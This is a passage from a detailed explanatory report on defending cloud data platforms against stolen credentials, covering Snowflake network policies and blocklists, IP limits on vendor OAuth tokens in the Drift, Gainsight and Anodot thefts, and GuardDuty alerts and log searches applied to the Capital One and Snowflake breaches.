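  VALUE_LIST = ('0.0.0.0/0');

CREATE NETWORK POLICY endpoint_only
  ALLOWED_NETWORK_RULE_LIST = ('allow_our_endpoint')
  BLOCKED_NETWORK_RULE_LIST = ('block_public');
```

Blocking the range 0.0.0.0/0 does not block the company's own servers, although the range includes private addresses. Snowflake ignores the IPv4 rules when a request arrives by private connection and the allowed list contains an endpoint rule. The blocking rule does stop the thief's login from 45.155.91.99.

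If a network policy has no IPv6 rules, Snowflake evaluates IPv6 requests against the IPv4 rules alone. An IPv6 address can't match an allowed IPv4 range, so an ordinary allowlist should refuse the request. The outcome is less clear for a policy that relies on blocking 0.0.0.0/0, so the administrator should test such a policy or also block ::/0, the equivalent IPv6 range.

### The separate switch for internal stages

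A network policy controls connections to the Snowflake service, where users log in and run queries. It does not automatically control access to the internal stage, where the 2024 thieves put their files before downloading them. For accounts on Amazon's cloud, the account administrator has to turn on a separate setting:

```
ALTER ACCOUNT SET
  ENFORCE_NETWORK_RULES_FOR_INTERNAL_STAGES = true;
```

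The switch would have made no difference if the office_only policy had already stopped the login, but it matters more when a thief can get into the service from an allowed network. Snowflake's documentation mentions errors when fetching "scoped credentials" from the Amazon service that issues temporary keys. This suggests a user's program receives temporary keys and uses them to download files directly from Amazon storage. Without the switch, a thief on a company computer could perhaps copy those keys to a machine outside the allowed network and download the files there, much as Thompson did with Capital One's role credentials. Turning the switch on would make the storage reject requests from that machine.

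The switch has several limits of its own:

- It uses only network rules. Older policies list addresses directly, and Snowflake ignores those lists for internal stages, so legitimate downloads can fail until the administrator rewrites them as rules.
- IPv6 rules and policies on security integrations don't protect the internal stage.
- An endpoint needs one rule for the service and another, with the mode INTERNAL_STAGE, for the stage.
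- It doesn't work on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers there can instead use a function that blocks all public traffic to the stage, described in Snowflake's *SYSTEM$BLOCK_INTERNAL_STAGES_PUBLIC_ACCESS*, once they have a working private connection.
- Storage volumes that Snowflake manages for another table format, Apache Iceberg, have a switch of their own.

Policies that protect an internal stage also have size limits, which depend on the edition of Snowflake the customer has bought.

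| Edition | IPv4 ranges | Amazon VPC endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and Enterprise | 10 per network rule | 7 per network policy |
| Business Critical and higher | About 250 per network policy | About 200 per network policy |

A range counts once, however many addresses it contains, so a company that runs short of space may be tempted to replace several small ranges with one large one. A /16 range contains 65,536 addresses, and if it belongs to an internet provider, most of them will be used by people outside the company. Sending staff through a few company VPN addresses saves space without allowing connections from so many outsiders.

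### Restricting where query results can go

Snowflake also has settings that limit unloading, which means writing a table or query result to files. Snowflake (2020) recommended three of them to prevent data theft. They centre on storage integrations, in which an administrator lists the outside storage locations that users may write to. If a company requires a storage integration and an employee tries to copy a customer table to a personal storage account that isn't on the list, Snowflake blocks the copy.

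The three settings would not have stopped the downloads Mandiant described, because they apply to external storage and the thieves used an internal stage.

A fourth setting, PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES, does cover internal stages and would have blocked the COPY INTO command. But in 2024 it was weak protection against a stolen login, because any user could set it at the user level until an update in 2025, according to Snowflake's notice of the change. A thief whose command was blocked could presumably have turned off the setting for the stolen login and tried again. Since the update, only an account administrator can change it.

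| Setting | What it restricts | Effect on the recorded downloads |
|---|---|---|
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_CREATION | Creating external stages without an approved integration | None |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_OPERATION | Using existing external stages without one | None |
| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL | Writing straight to an outside storage address | None |
| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES | Writing files to an internal stage | Blocks COPY INTO, but in 2024 the thief could probably turn it off |

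Today, a thief who can't unload data may still be able to read tables with SELECT, as the 2024 thieves sometimes did, and save the rows to a file. Repeating this for hundreds of large tables might be slower than unloading them, but the 2024 thieves had weeks and had automated some of their queries.

A thief who finds internal stages blocked could try an external one, so a company needs all four settings to cover both routes. Some of the stolen logins may have had the rights to remove these settings. SpecterOps infers from the commands that the thieves' accounts had administrator rights or something close to them, and points out that contractors who run a company's Snowflake account often have such rights. A network policy protects better against a thief with an administrator's password, who would have to get past it to log in before being able to change it.

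The unloading settings are more useful against a careless or dishonest employee with ordinary permissions, the case Snowflake described in 2020. They also help against a thief who got in from an allowed network and has only a limited role.

### Snowflake's own blocklist

In June 2025, about a year after the thefts became public, Snowflake introduced Malicious IP Protection. *Monthly Snowflake Unofficial Release Notes* (2025) lists it as on by default and needing no configuration. The service blocks connections from IP addresses on a list that Snowflake compiles from outside security companies' data.

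The list has four categories: anonymous VPN services, anonymous proxies, Tor exit nodes, and addresses linked to malware or automated password guessing. Snowflake also rates each address as high or low risk. According to an early version of Snowflake's *Malicious IP Protection*, the service blocked only high-risk addresses and would block low-risk ones later. According to *恶意 IP 防护*, a later version on Snowflake's Chinese site, the service now blocks both by default.

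The thieves mostly logged in through Mullvad and Private Internet Access, VPN services of the kind that the blocklist covers. The blocklist could therefore have refused many of the recorded logins, but only those from addresses that Snowflake had listed. The servers that the thieves rented from ALEXHOST, the Moldovan hosting company, are harder to block because the company also has ordinary customers and a newly rented server may have no history of malicious use.

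| Source of the login | Allowlist of company networks | Malicious IP Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mullvad or Private Internet Access | Refuses | Refuses if the address is on the list |
| A server at ALEXHOST | Refuses | Probably allows, unless someone has already reported the address |
| 45.155.91.99 | Refuses | Uncertain, because HC3 does not give the owner or category |
| The thief's home connection | Refuses | Probably allows |
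| A hijacked computer in the customer's office | Allows | Probably allows |

Snowflake shared almost 300 suspicious IP addresses with customers in 2024, by Pernet's count. Blocking them would have helped against a repeat attack from the same addresses, but by then the thieves had already taken the data. An attacker can get past any blocklist by using an address that nobody has reported yet, such as that of a newly rented server, a phone connection or a relay through someone's home.

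Getting past an allowlist takes more work, because the attacker has to control a computer on an allowed network or log in to the company's VPN. Infostealer malware may collect a saved VPN password along with the Snowflake one, so the VPN should require a second proof of identity.

Malicious IP Protection has exceptions too. Snowflake's *Malicious IP Protection updates* (2026) introduced a way for customers to see blocked logins and to opt out of low-risk categories that affect legitimate users. If an administrator opts out of the anonymous VPN category because one employee uses such a service, a thief can also use the low-risk addresses in that category. Snowflake lets the administrator limit the exception to that employee. Customers can't opt out of the blocking of high-risk addresses.

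The blocklist's big advantage is that it protects customers who do nothing. All of the 2024 victims could have set a network policy, but none had.

### Remote staff, contractors and vendors

An allowlist is easiest to run when everyone works in an office with a fixed IP address, but many Snowflake users don't. Datadog Security Labs points out that remote workers normally log in from residential internet providers, whose addresses can change without warning. Listing each worker's home IP address would require constant edits, and a thief could get in from an old address that had been reassigned to someone else.

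In 2024, Snowflake suggested allowing traffic only from trusted locations, such as a VPN or the shared public address of a company's cloud servers. Remote staff connect to the VPN first, so their traffic reaches Snowflake from the VPN's address instead of their home address. The company has to pay for the VPN and keep it running, and an outage stops everyone from using Snowflake.

Contractors are the hardest users to fit into a network policy and among the most dangerous to exempt from it, since some of the infected computers in the 2024 thefts belonged to contractors. If a customer had put such a contractor's home IP address on its allowlist, a thief who could route traffic through the infected computer would have got past the policy. A virtual desktop on the customer's own network is safer because the contractor's computer never connects to Snowflake directly.

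The vendor of outside software may change the addresses it connects from without asking the customer. By October 2025, Snowflake had added ready-made network rules, which it keeps up to date, for popular online services, according to its *What's New in Security* (2025). These rules save work, but the customer still has to trust all traffic from the vendor's network, including requests made with a stolen vendor token.

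These costs may explain why Snowflake did not make allowlists compulsory. In 2024 it was planning to require controls "like multi-factor authentication (MFA) or network policies", according to a statement quoted by The Stack. It later required MFA, but network policies remain optional. MFA works from any location, so it causes less trouble for people who travel.

A program that runs a report every night can't approve a login on a phone, but it usually runs on a server with a fixed address. A network policy that restricts the program's account to that address takes little work to maintain and makes stolen credentials for the account useless elsewhere. A company that can't yet restrict all its staff could start with these accounts and those of its administrators.

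### Replaying old logins against a draft policy

The fear of locking people out is a good reason to test a policy first. Snowflake now has a tool for this, which became generally available on 13 March 2026, according to Snowflake's *Network Policy Advisor* (2026). The manual, Snowflake's *Network policy advisor*, sets out a procedure that a security administrator can follow for one user or the whole account:

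1. Run RECOMMEND_NETWORK_POLICY over a chosen period, which is 30 days in Snowflake's example. The advisor reads the history of incoming connections and drafts the commands for a policy.
2. Review the addresses in the draft, then create the rules and the policy without activating them.
3. Run EVALUATE_CANDIDATE_NETWORK_POLICY, which simulates which addresses the policy would allow or block.
4. Add legitimate addresses that the policy would block, remove any that should not be there, and run the simulation again.
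5. Activate the policy when the results are acceptable.

If a 2024 victim had been able to use the advisor in March, before a thief first logged in to its account in April, the draft policy would have contained the usual office and VPN addresses. If the administrator had evaluated the draft again in May without activating it, the simulation should have shown 45.155.91.99 among the addresses the policy would block. The administrator might then have asked who was using that address.

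If the same administrator had first run the advisor in May, the history would have included the thief's logins, and the draft could have included the thief's address as a normal source of traffic. Snowflake warns that the advisor doesn't judge whether an address is correct or safe, so the administrator has to find the owner of every unfamiliar address before approving the draft. A network that belongs to Mullvad or a foreign hosting company needs a good explanation.

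## Address limits tested by stolen tokens in 2025 and 2026

The Capital One and Snowflake thieves never ran into a source restriction, so we can only infer what one would have done. In August 2025, another group was using access tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot for sales teams, to copy data from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep their customer records. The group ran into a source restriction at Okta, a company that sells login software.

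### Tokens stolen from Drift

A company that wants Drift to use its Salesforce records approves the connection once. Salesforce then gives Drift a token through OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another without a password. The token is a string of characters that Drift's servers send with their requests, and anyone who copies it can send the same requests. Foulger (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* that the thieves needed no further authentication.

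According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the thieves got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, as early as March 2025. They later entered Drift's Amazon environment and obtained Drift customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The thieves counted the records of each type, exported them in bulk and searched the results for passwords, Amazon keys and Snowflake tokens. Google, which published the report, later knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

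Google listed 20 addresses that the thieves used. Eighteen were Tor exit nodes, one belonged to the hosting company DigitalOcean and one to Amazon. An FBI alert lists the same 20. An allowlist of Drift's own servers would have blocked the Tor and DigitalOcean addresses. It might not have blocked the Amazon address, because Drift also ran on Amazon and Google doesn't say who was renting that server. The thieves were probably renting it, but even then, a customer who had allowed a wide range of Amazon addresses so that Drift could connect might have let it in.

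Foulger describes a customer of the security company Darktrace whose Drift account logged in from the DigitalOcean address on 18 August. Within a minute, the thieves had run queries, started a bulk job and sent a deletion request. An address check happens before Salesforce returns any data, so it doesn't depend on somebody reading an alarm in time.

### Okta's refusal

Okta was also a Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the company searched its logs after hearing of the theft and found attempts to use its Drift token to reach its Salesforce data. The attempts failed because they came from an address Okta had not authorized. Okta compared them with Google's list and concluded that the same thieves had targeted it.

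Okta sells security products and is reporting on its own success. Its post includes no log entries and doesn't date the attempts. Still, the address limit it credits is a Salesforce feature, not an Okta product, and a refused request in a log is fairly direct evidence that the limit worked.

Zscaler, another security company, lost data to the same thieves. It had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. A week after the thefts ended, Salesforce warned Zscaler that unauthorized addresses were using the token. By then the thieves had customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the text of some support cases. CyberScoop reports that the theft convinced Zscaler that it needed to limit which addresses can use a token and replace tokens more often. Comparing the two companies is useful, but they may have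 differed in other ways too.

Other targets with the same control are hard to find. Elastic (2025), a software company, also used Drift and found no effect on its Salesforce data. That doesn't show Elastic had an address limit, since the thieves may never have tried its token. Elastic also found that a separate Drift connection had exposed one email account. An address limit on Salesforce can't protect a token for another service, so each connection needs its own limit.

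Okta's address limit stopped the attack, but the thieves barely tried to get around it. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that there was a "short burst of attempts" and that the thieves were not persistent. He suspects that one script worked through all the stolen tokens. The thieves had hundreds of other companies to steal from, so they had little reason to try Okta again from an address it allowed.

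The attackers had been inside Drift's Amazon environment, so they may have been able to send requests from Drift's own servers. Okta's address limit would presumably have accepted those requests.

### The Gainsight tokens

In a similar theft that autumn, thieves used Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, advised those firms to check their logs from 23 October to 20 November 2025 for unfamiliar IP addresses, especially those of VPN and proxy services such as Mullvad and Surfshark. The Snowflake thieves had used Mullvad the year before.

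Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce*, told Gainsight's customers that Salesforce had detected requests from addresses not on an approved list. Since Salesforce could distinguish these requests from Gainsight's usual ones by their addresses, a customer's address rule could have refused them.

At that point Krempges knew of three affected organizations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) later reported that the tokens of more than 200 organizations had been accessed. Okta also used Gainsight and reports no loss, but this time it doesn't describe a refused request, so the case adds little evidence that its address limit works. According to the post, Drift and Gainsight had both declared their address ranges before the attacks, so customers could have written the rules in time.

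Blocking the thieves' known addresses would have been a poor substitute for an allowlist of Gainsight's servers, which works without knowing the thieves' addresses. Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach* reports that Salesforce expected to find more signs of the attack, and that Gainsight published a longer list of addresses than Salesforce did.

### Why a second factor doesn't protect a machine

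Snowflake's mandatory multi-factor authentication protects employees' logins, but a program can't approve a login on a phone, so it has to use a credential it can store.

Many programs now log in with a key pair. An administrator generates two linked keys, registers the public one with a Snowflake user and gives the private one to the program. The program signs its login with the private key, and Snowflake checks the signature with the public one. Adobe, whose software can import data from Snowflake, told customers to switch to key pairs because password logins for the connection would end in November 2025. IBM's *How to configure Snowflake Data Server connection with key pair authentication* also recommends them.

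Signing logins with a private key is safer than using a password, because nobody can guess the key and the program never sends it to Snowflake. But the key is usually a file, and a thief who copies it from a vendor's server can sign logins too. A stolen token is even simpler to use, because the thief only has to attach it to a request. A useful second check for a machine has to depend on something the thief can't copy along with the credential, such as the network the machine connects from.

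### The Anodot thefts

Anodot looks for unusual changes in companies' business data, so its software needs standing access to that data. In April 2026, thieves used tokens stolen from Anodot to get into its customers' Snowflake accounts.

Mitiga's *ShinyHunters, Snowflake, and Rockstar* (2026) gives the timeline. On 4 April Anodot's status page showed that all its data collectors were down. On 7 April the news site BleepingComputer reported thefts from more than a dozen companies, for which the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. The games company Rockstar confirmed a limited loss on 12 April. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) reports that the video site Vimeo also confirmed a loss, mostly of technical data and video titles, with some email addresses.

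Customers seem to have had an easy way to restrict Anodot's access. An undated Anodot help page lists one address for its American servers, 34.235.246.239, and one for its European servers, 3.75.110.202. Anodot's Snowflake instructions tell customers to add these servers to their firewall's allowlist, but that doesn't necessarily keep anyone else out. A customer could have done so by giving Anodot's Snowflake user a network policy that allowed only the relevant address.

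The public record doesn't show whether any victim had such a policy or which addresses the thieves used. Mitiga wrote on 8 May that nobody had released any technical traces of the attack, so outsiders can't tell whether the thieves connected from Anodot's own servers.

| Thieves' connection | No address limit on Anodot's user | Only Anodot's address allowed |
|---|---|---|
| From another network | Snowflake accepts the stolen credentials | Snowflake refuses them |
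| From Anodot's own servers | Snowflake accepts them | Snowflake accepts them |

Three of the four combinations lead to a theft, and the published facts fit all three. Most likely, the victims had no limit and the thieves connected from elsewhere. The Drift thieves had also been inside their vendor's environment, and Google found that they still used Tor. However, Snowflake's own blocklist has covered many Tor and VPN addresses since 2025, so thieves on an outside network would have needed addresses that the list missed.

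The cases in which companies escaped don't show whether address limits stop thieves with stolen tokens. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* (2026) quotes the payments company Payoneer as saying the Anodot incident had not affected it, but Payoneer gave no reason. The thieves also tried to take data from Salesforce and failed, but they attributed this to AI detection, not to an address limit.

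RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hospitality companies, reports that Snowflake locked the accounts that might have been affected and found no compromise of its own systems. This is consistent with the other reports, because the thieves had valid credentials and didn't need to break into Snowflake.

### Attacks through the vendor's own servers

Two attacks in the summer of 2026 show how a thief could satisfy an address limit. The first was on Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* reports that the attackers entered Klue's servers on 11 June with an old credential made for an abandoned prototype. They then changed Klue's code to collect the tokens that its customers used for Salesforce, Slack and other services.

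FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* lists suspicious addresses for firms to look for in their logs, so at least some of the requests probably came from outside Klue. An allowlist could have blocked those. But attackers who can change the code on Klue's servers could presumably also make the servers send the requests, which would then come from Klue's usual address.

Such requests would be hard to spot. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes earlier thefts in which the activity often looked the same as an integration's normal work, and treats the Klue theft as part of the same pattern.

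The second attack, in August, was on users of Metabase, a program that companies connect to their databases to analyse the contents. Al-Sakran (2026), in *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker used a flaw that Metabase didn't know about. According to Checkly's *Metabase Security Incident* (2026), the attacker got an administrator's session on the copy of Metabase that the vendor ran for Checkly, a software company, and through it could read a database with a copy of Checkly's operational data. Scalingo's *SSB-2026-004* (2026) reports that two sets of attackers used the same flaw to take data from the company's data warehouse.

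The attackers didn't have to connect from outside with a stolen database credential, because Metabase already had a working connection. Their queries presumably reached each database from the server that ran Metabase, so a database allowlist that allowed Metabase's server would have allowed these queries too.

An address limit one step earlier, on Metabase itself, might have helped. The attacker connected from outside, and Al-Sakran describes access keys being created on two customers' copies from a single address. If those customers had let only their own staff's networks reach Metabase, the attacker could not have used the flaw from that address. Customers can set such a limit only if their vendor offers it.

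### What is known about ASOS

On 6 October 2026, customers of the British clothing retailer ASOS received a phone notification in which an attacker claimed to have broken into the company's Snowflake data. *ASOS Confirms Data Breach Linked to Stolen Employee Credentials* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacker had obtained an employee's login by impersonating a trusted contact, then used it to get information from outside platforms that ASOS relied on.

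The attacker told the BBC that they got in through Simon AI, a marketing service that runs on Snowflake's technology. Neither ASOS nor Simon AI's owner had confirmed this when Poireault wrote. Snowflake reported no compromise of its platform, but that doesn't rule out a theft from a customer's account, since the 2024 thefts also happened without a platform compromise.

Poireault's report doesn't mention the attacker's addresses or any address limit on the platforms, so the case isn't evidence for or against address limits. Unlike the stolen tokens, the credential belonged to a person, so a second factor could have helped, unless the attacker also tricked the employee into approving the login. If the platform supported address limits, one tied to ASOS's company VPN could also have blocked the login.

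### Why many companies don't limit tokens by address

The usual reason is the work involved. CyberScoop describes address limits for program access as manual, often laborious and dependent on every vendor in the chain. Bradbury describes days or weeks of testing and investigation, and wants vendors to reduce the job to "a matter of clicks". Okta also restricted its staff's access to Salesforce, which required putting every employee on a VPN with fixed exit addresses.

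Okta wanted address limits on all its online applications but found that many providers had no such feature. Salesforce has the feature, but according to an older manual page, *Connected App IP Relaxation and Continuous IP Enforcement*, it generally enforces the limits on a connected program only if an administrator has set them on the user's profile. An administrator can also relax the limits for a particular program.

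The customer also needs stable addresses from the vendor. ALTR provides the commands for a Snowflake policy that restricts ALTR's user to three ranges of 16 addresses each, and the set-up for Hunters, a security service, restricts one of its Snowflake users in the same way. DataHub also uses fixed addresses, but they vary by region, so it doesn't publish a universal list and each customer has to obtain the right ones for its own set-up.

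Okta recommends another method that doesn't depend on addresses, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The vendor's program holds a private key and signs a short proof with each request. The receiving service checks that the proof matches the key linked to the token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. But a thief who finds the private key stored beside the token can copy both, and an intruder who controls the vendor's server can have it sign requests. Okta also has a commercial reason to promote DPoP, because it sells products that support it.

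## Alarms from GuardDuty and from Snowflake's own logs

A company without an address limit can still catch a thief who uses stolen credentials if something raises an alarm and somebody acts on it in time. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, reads a customer's logs and raises alerts, called findings, that Amazon rates Low, Medium or High. It does not block requests itself. Snowflake customers can search similar records of their own logins and queries.

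### The logs behind the findings

GuardDuty's basic service reads three kinds of log, according to LogForge's *AWS GuardDuty*. VPC flow logs record the connections that servers make and receive. DNS logs record the names that servers look up. CloudTrail's management events record requests that create, change or list things in an account, such as Thompson's request to list all of Capital One's buckets.

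Reading a file is a different kind of event, which GuardDuty analyses only if the customer has turned on S3 Protection. AWS's *Amazon S3 Protection in Amazon GuardDuty* explains that this option covers all of a customer's buckets but skips anonymous requests, because a file that anyone can read is already public. Requests made with stolen credentials are not anonymous, so GuardDuty analyses them.

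Some GuardDuty findings follow a fixed rule, such as the one raised when a computer outside Amazon uses credentials that Amazon issued to a server. Others compare a request with a baseline that GuardDuty has learned from the customer's past activity. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types*, the comparison takes into account the user, the location, the type of request, the bucket and the number of requests.

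The table combines that page with AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*.

| Event | How GuardDuty recognizes it | Severity | Needs S3 Protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a server's credentials outside Amazon | Fixed rule, with learned exceptions | High | Only for file requests |
| Listing an account's resources through Tor | Fixed rule | Medium | No |
| Listing an account's resources in an unusual way | Learned baseline | Low | No |
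| Listing a bucket's files through Tor | Fixed rule | Medium | Yes |
| Reading files in an unusual way | Learned baseline | High | Yes |
| Reading files from an address on a threat list | Fixed rule | High | Yes |

WAF-Role did not normally list buckets, so Thompson's listing was a strong clue. But GuardDuty rates unusual listing as Low, and a busy security team that starts with the High findings might never get to it.

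### The Capital One theft with the 2019 service

GuardDuty was about 16 months old when Thompson copied the files. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty* shows which parts of it existed by then.

In March 2019, GuardDuty did not cover the reading of files, so it would have raised no alarm in response to the sync commands. Amazon added that coverage on 31 July 2020, 16 months after the theft. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty expands threat detection coverage* (2020) describes requests to list, upload and download files as a new source of data for the service.

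The finding for use of a server's credentials outside Amazon was almost certainly available. The history shows that it was renamed in September 2021, but has no entry after February 2018 that could mark its introduction. The same reasoning applies to the finding for listing resources through Tor.

A GuardDuty alert that Amazon retired in October 2020 might also have helped. According to AWS's *Retired finding types*, GuardDuty raised this Medium-severity finding when a server received a connection from a Tor exit node. The U.S. Attorney's Office complaint mentions such connections to Capital One's server. However, some ordinary visitors to a public website use Tor for privacy, so the alert would have been weak evidence of an attack.

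| Step | GuardDuty in March 2019 | GuardDuty in 2026, with S3 Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the firewall server | Medium, for any that came through Tor | Probably nothing |
| 22 March, bucket listings from Tor | High for the server's credentials, Medium for Tor | The same, and Low for unusual listing |
| 22 March, sync commands from IPredator | Nothing | High for the server's credentials, High for unusual reading |
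| 21 April, bucket listing from IPredator | High for the server's credentials | The same, and probably Low for unusual listing |

The High rating in the 2019 column is today's rating, and the release history lists no change to it. In 2019, GuardDuty also had a finding for unusual probing of permissions, which Amazon rated High if the caller used a server's credentials. Amazon's example is a request to describe servers, so it is unclear whether a bucket listing would have counted.

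The older service should therefore have raised a High finding on the day of the theft, even though it could not detect the copying. Thompson needed the bucket names for her sync commands, so she probably listed the buckets first, and the alarm might have come before she copied any files.

Amazon's documentation for these findings gives no limit on how long GuardDuty may take to raise them. The best hint about the delay is in *Respond to IAM Role credential exfiltration*, a training exercise in which students take a server's credentials and use them elsewhere. Its instructions are to refresh the page or wait a few minutes if the finding doesn't appear.

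Some of Thompson's other victims might also have noticed her mining cryptocurrency on their servers. In November 2018, Amazon added a GuardDuty finding for servers that look up domain names associated with cryptocurrency. Her programs could have triggered it if they looked up such a name.

### What the newer findings add

In 2019, GuardDuty might have raised no finding about the use of the credentials if the thief had already known the bucket's name and skipped the bucket listing. In 2026 it would also raise High-severity findings about the copying, so the alarm would no longer depend on the listing.

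GuardDuty's first finding for unusual reading came with the 2020 update. Amazon rated it Medium, or High if the reader used a server's credentials. In July 2022, AWS announced five newer findings with more context, including where users normally read a bucket from and how many files a user normally retrieves (AWS, 2022). With that context, an analyst could have seen immediately that WAF-Role was reading credit card applications from an unfamiliar network.

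GuardDuty also has findings for activity from IP addresses with a bad reputation. AWS extended these findings to S3 in December 2020 (*Amazon GuardDuty adds three new threat detections*, 2020). They would have flagged the sync commands only if IPredator's address was on Amazon's threat list, which is uncertain.

A newer GuardDuty feature, Extended Threat Detection, combines related signals from one account into a single finding about a multi-stage attack. This could help an analyst who would otherwise get separate alerts for the credentials, the listing and the reading.

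GuardDuty's S3 Protection was on by default for new customers from 31 July 2020, but existing customers had to turn it on themselves. A company that was using GuardDuty before that date should check whether S3 Protection is on.

### How a thief could avoid an alarm

A thief could once avoid the main finding by using the stolen credentials on a server in their own Amazon account, because the finding covered only computers outside Amazon. Amazon closed this gap in January 2022 by adding a finding for credentials used from another Amazon account (AWS, 2022). Its severity is High if the two accounts are unrelated and Medium if the same GuardDuty administrator manages both.

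A thief who sends requests through the company's own server is harder to catch, because the credentials are used from the server they belong to and neither finding applies. The learned baseline might still help, because Thompson used WAF-Role to read files that the role did not usually open. This is an advantage over a source restriction, which accepts every request from a listed network. But a patient thief could stay close to the baseline by reading a few files a day from a bucket that the server already uses.

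A thief could also benefit from the learned exceptions. If a server's credentials keep being used from the same outside computer, GuardDuty treats this as expected and stops raising the finding for that computer. This reduces false alarms, but if nobody responds to the first alerts, it may also stop alerts about the thief's computer. Capital One's logs contain three IPredator addresses, on different days, so the March activity would probably not have silenced the April alarm.

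Customers can also hide findings with a suppression rule. AWS recommends this for companies whose servers reach the internet through an office gateway, because their requests then appear to come from outside Amazon. The rule should name the gateway's address as well as the type of finding, because a rule with only the type would also hide Thompson's requests.

### How Capital One handled its alerts

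Capital One kept better records than many companies. Its logs showed how often WAF-Role had opened a particular file, so the bank must have been recording reads of individual files. It had evidence of the theft for 117 days before the outside tip, but apparently nobody recognized it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, examined Capital One after the theft. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had failed to establish appropriate risk management for its cloud systems. The missing parts included certain network security controls, adequate controls against data loss and "effective dispositioning of alerts". Dispositioning an alert means deciding what it is and what to do about it.

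That last phrase suggests the bank had alerts but did not handle them properly. But the order does not name a tool or a particular alert, so it does not establish that an alarm went off on 22 March. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

According to the order, internal auditors also missed numerous gaps in the cloud controls. When they did raise concerns, the board failed in some cases to hold managers accountable. A new alarm would not have fixed this, since the same managers would have been responsible for acting on it.

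The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million on 6 August 2020, citing its failure to assess the risks before moving to the cloud and to correct the deficiencies in time.

### Forty minutes of copying

An alarm limits the loss only if somebody cuts off the thief before the copying ends. The copying time depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ megabits per second

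Neither figure is public for Capital One. If each applicant's record took a kilobyte, the total would be about 100 GB, or perhaps 30 GB compressed. At 100 megabits a second, a plausible speed for a home connection, 30 GB would take 40 minutes to transfer and 100 GB would take 2 hours and 13 minutes.

The next table assumes that a finding appears five minutes after the first file leaves.

| Response | Time until the cut-off | Share of 30 GB lost | Share of 100 GB lost |
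|---|---|---|---|
| A program acts at once | 5 minutes | 13% | 4% |
| An analyst takes half an hour | 35 minutes | 88% | 26% |
| An analyst takes an hour | 65 minutes | All | 49% |
| Somebody reads the alert the next morning | 12 hours | All | All |

Even the fastest response would not prevent all the harm. If the records were spread evenly through the files, losing 13% of the files would expose about 13 million people.

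A slower connection or an earlier alarm could have given the bank more time. A VPN or Tor connection is often slower than the home line behind it, and at 20 megabits a second the 30 GB would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes to copy. The earlier alarm could have come from the bucket listing. If Thompson had spent half an hour studying the bucket names before copying anything, and an analyst had responded within 35 minutes of the listing, the bank would have lost at most five minutes' worth of files.

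An attacker who expects an alarm can copy the data faster. A rented server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 30 GB in four minutes, before the finding in this example appeared.

A customer can have GuardDuty findings sent to another program through Amazon's event service, but if the same activity continues, GuardDuty sends repeat notifications only every six hours by default. The customer can reduce this interval to 15 minutes. With the default setting, a team that missed the first message about Thompson's credentials could have finished its shift before the second arrived.

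The tip came 117 days after the copying, about 4,200 times as long as the 40 minutes. Even an alert read a day late would have been useful, because the bank could have closed the hole in the firewall 29 days before Thompson listed the buckets again, and before the file with her commands appeared on GitHub.

An alert in March might also have led to an earlier arrest. Prosecutors filed their complaint on 29 July, 12 days after the tip, which pointed to a web address containing Thompson's full name. The alert would have shown only the addresses of IPredator and Tor, so the investigation would probably have taken longer.

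### Traces in Snowflake's records

GuardDuty would not have detected the Snowflake thefts, because it reads the logs of a customer's Amazon accounts and the stolen tables were in Snowflake's accounts. Snowflake keeps its own records of logins, sessions and queries, and customers can search the past year of them. On 17 June 2024, after many of the thefts, Mandiant published a guide to searching these records, so the victims did not have the guide's searches ready when the thieves first logged in.

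Most steps of the theft left a trace, but nearly all the traces also have innocent explanations.

| Step | Trace in the records | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in through a VPN | A new address, with only a password | An employee who is travelling |
| Exploring with DBeaver or FROSTBITE | A program that this user has not used before | A new tool |
| Checking permissions | A burst of SHOW GRANT commands that name individual users | An administrator's review |
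| Choosing data | A jump in the number of different tables read | A new report |
| Writing and compressing files | COPY INTO commands | A backup |
| Downloading the files | GET commands | A regular export |

The burst of SHOW GRANT commands is especially useful because it comes before the loss. Mandiant saw it precede the copying in multiple cases.

The jump in tables was also very distinctive. Most accounts regularly use a limited set of tables, while a thief who doesn't know the database has to look through many. Mandiant recommends comparing each day's figure with that account's own average:

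rate = today's count ÷ average daily count × 100

Suppose an automated program reads 1,000 tables every day, and an employee who normally reads 5 suddenly reads 100. The program is at 100% of its usual count and the employee is at 2,000%, but a search for the largest raw counts would put the program first.

A less obvious sign that a person may have started using an automated account is a sudden, brief and unexplained drop in its error rate. An account that is badly set up may otherwise fail at the same task every day.

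TechNadu's *Around 165 Snowflake Customers Impacted in the Data Theft Incident* reports that the thieves repeated similar commands at numerous customers. Once an investigator had worked out the sequence at one company, later victims could have searched for it too.

### Noise and mistakes in the searches

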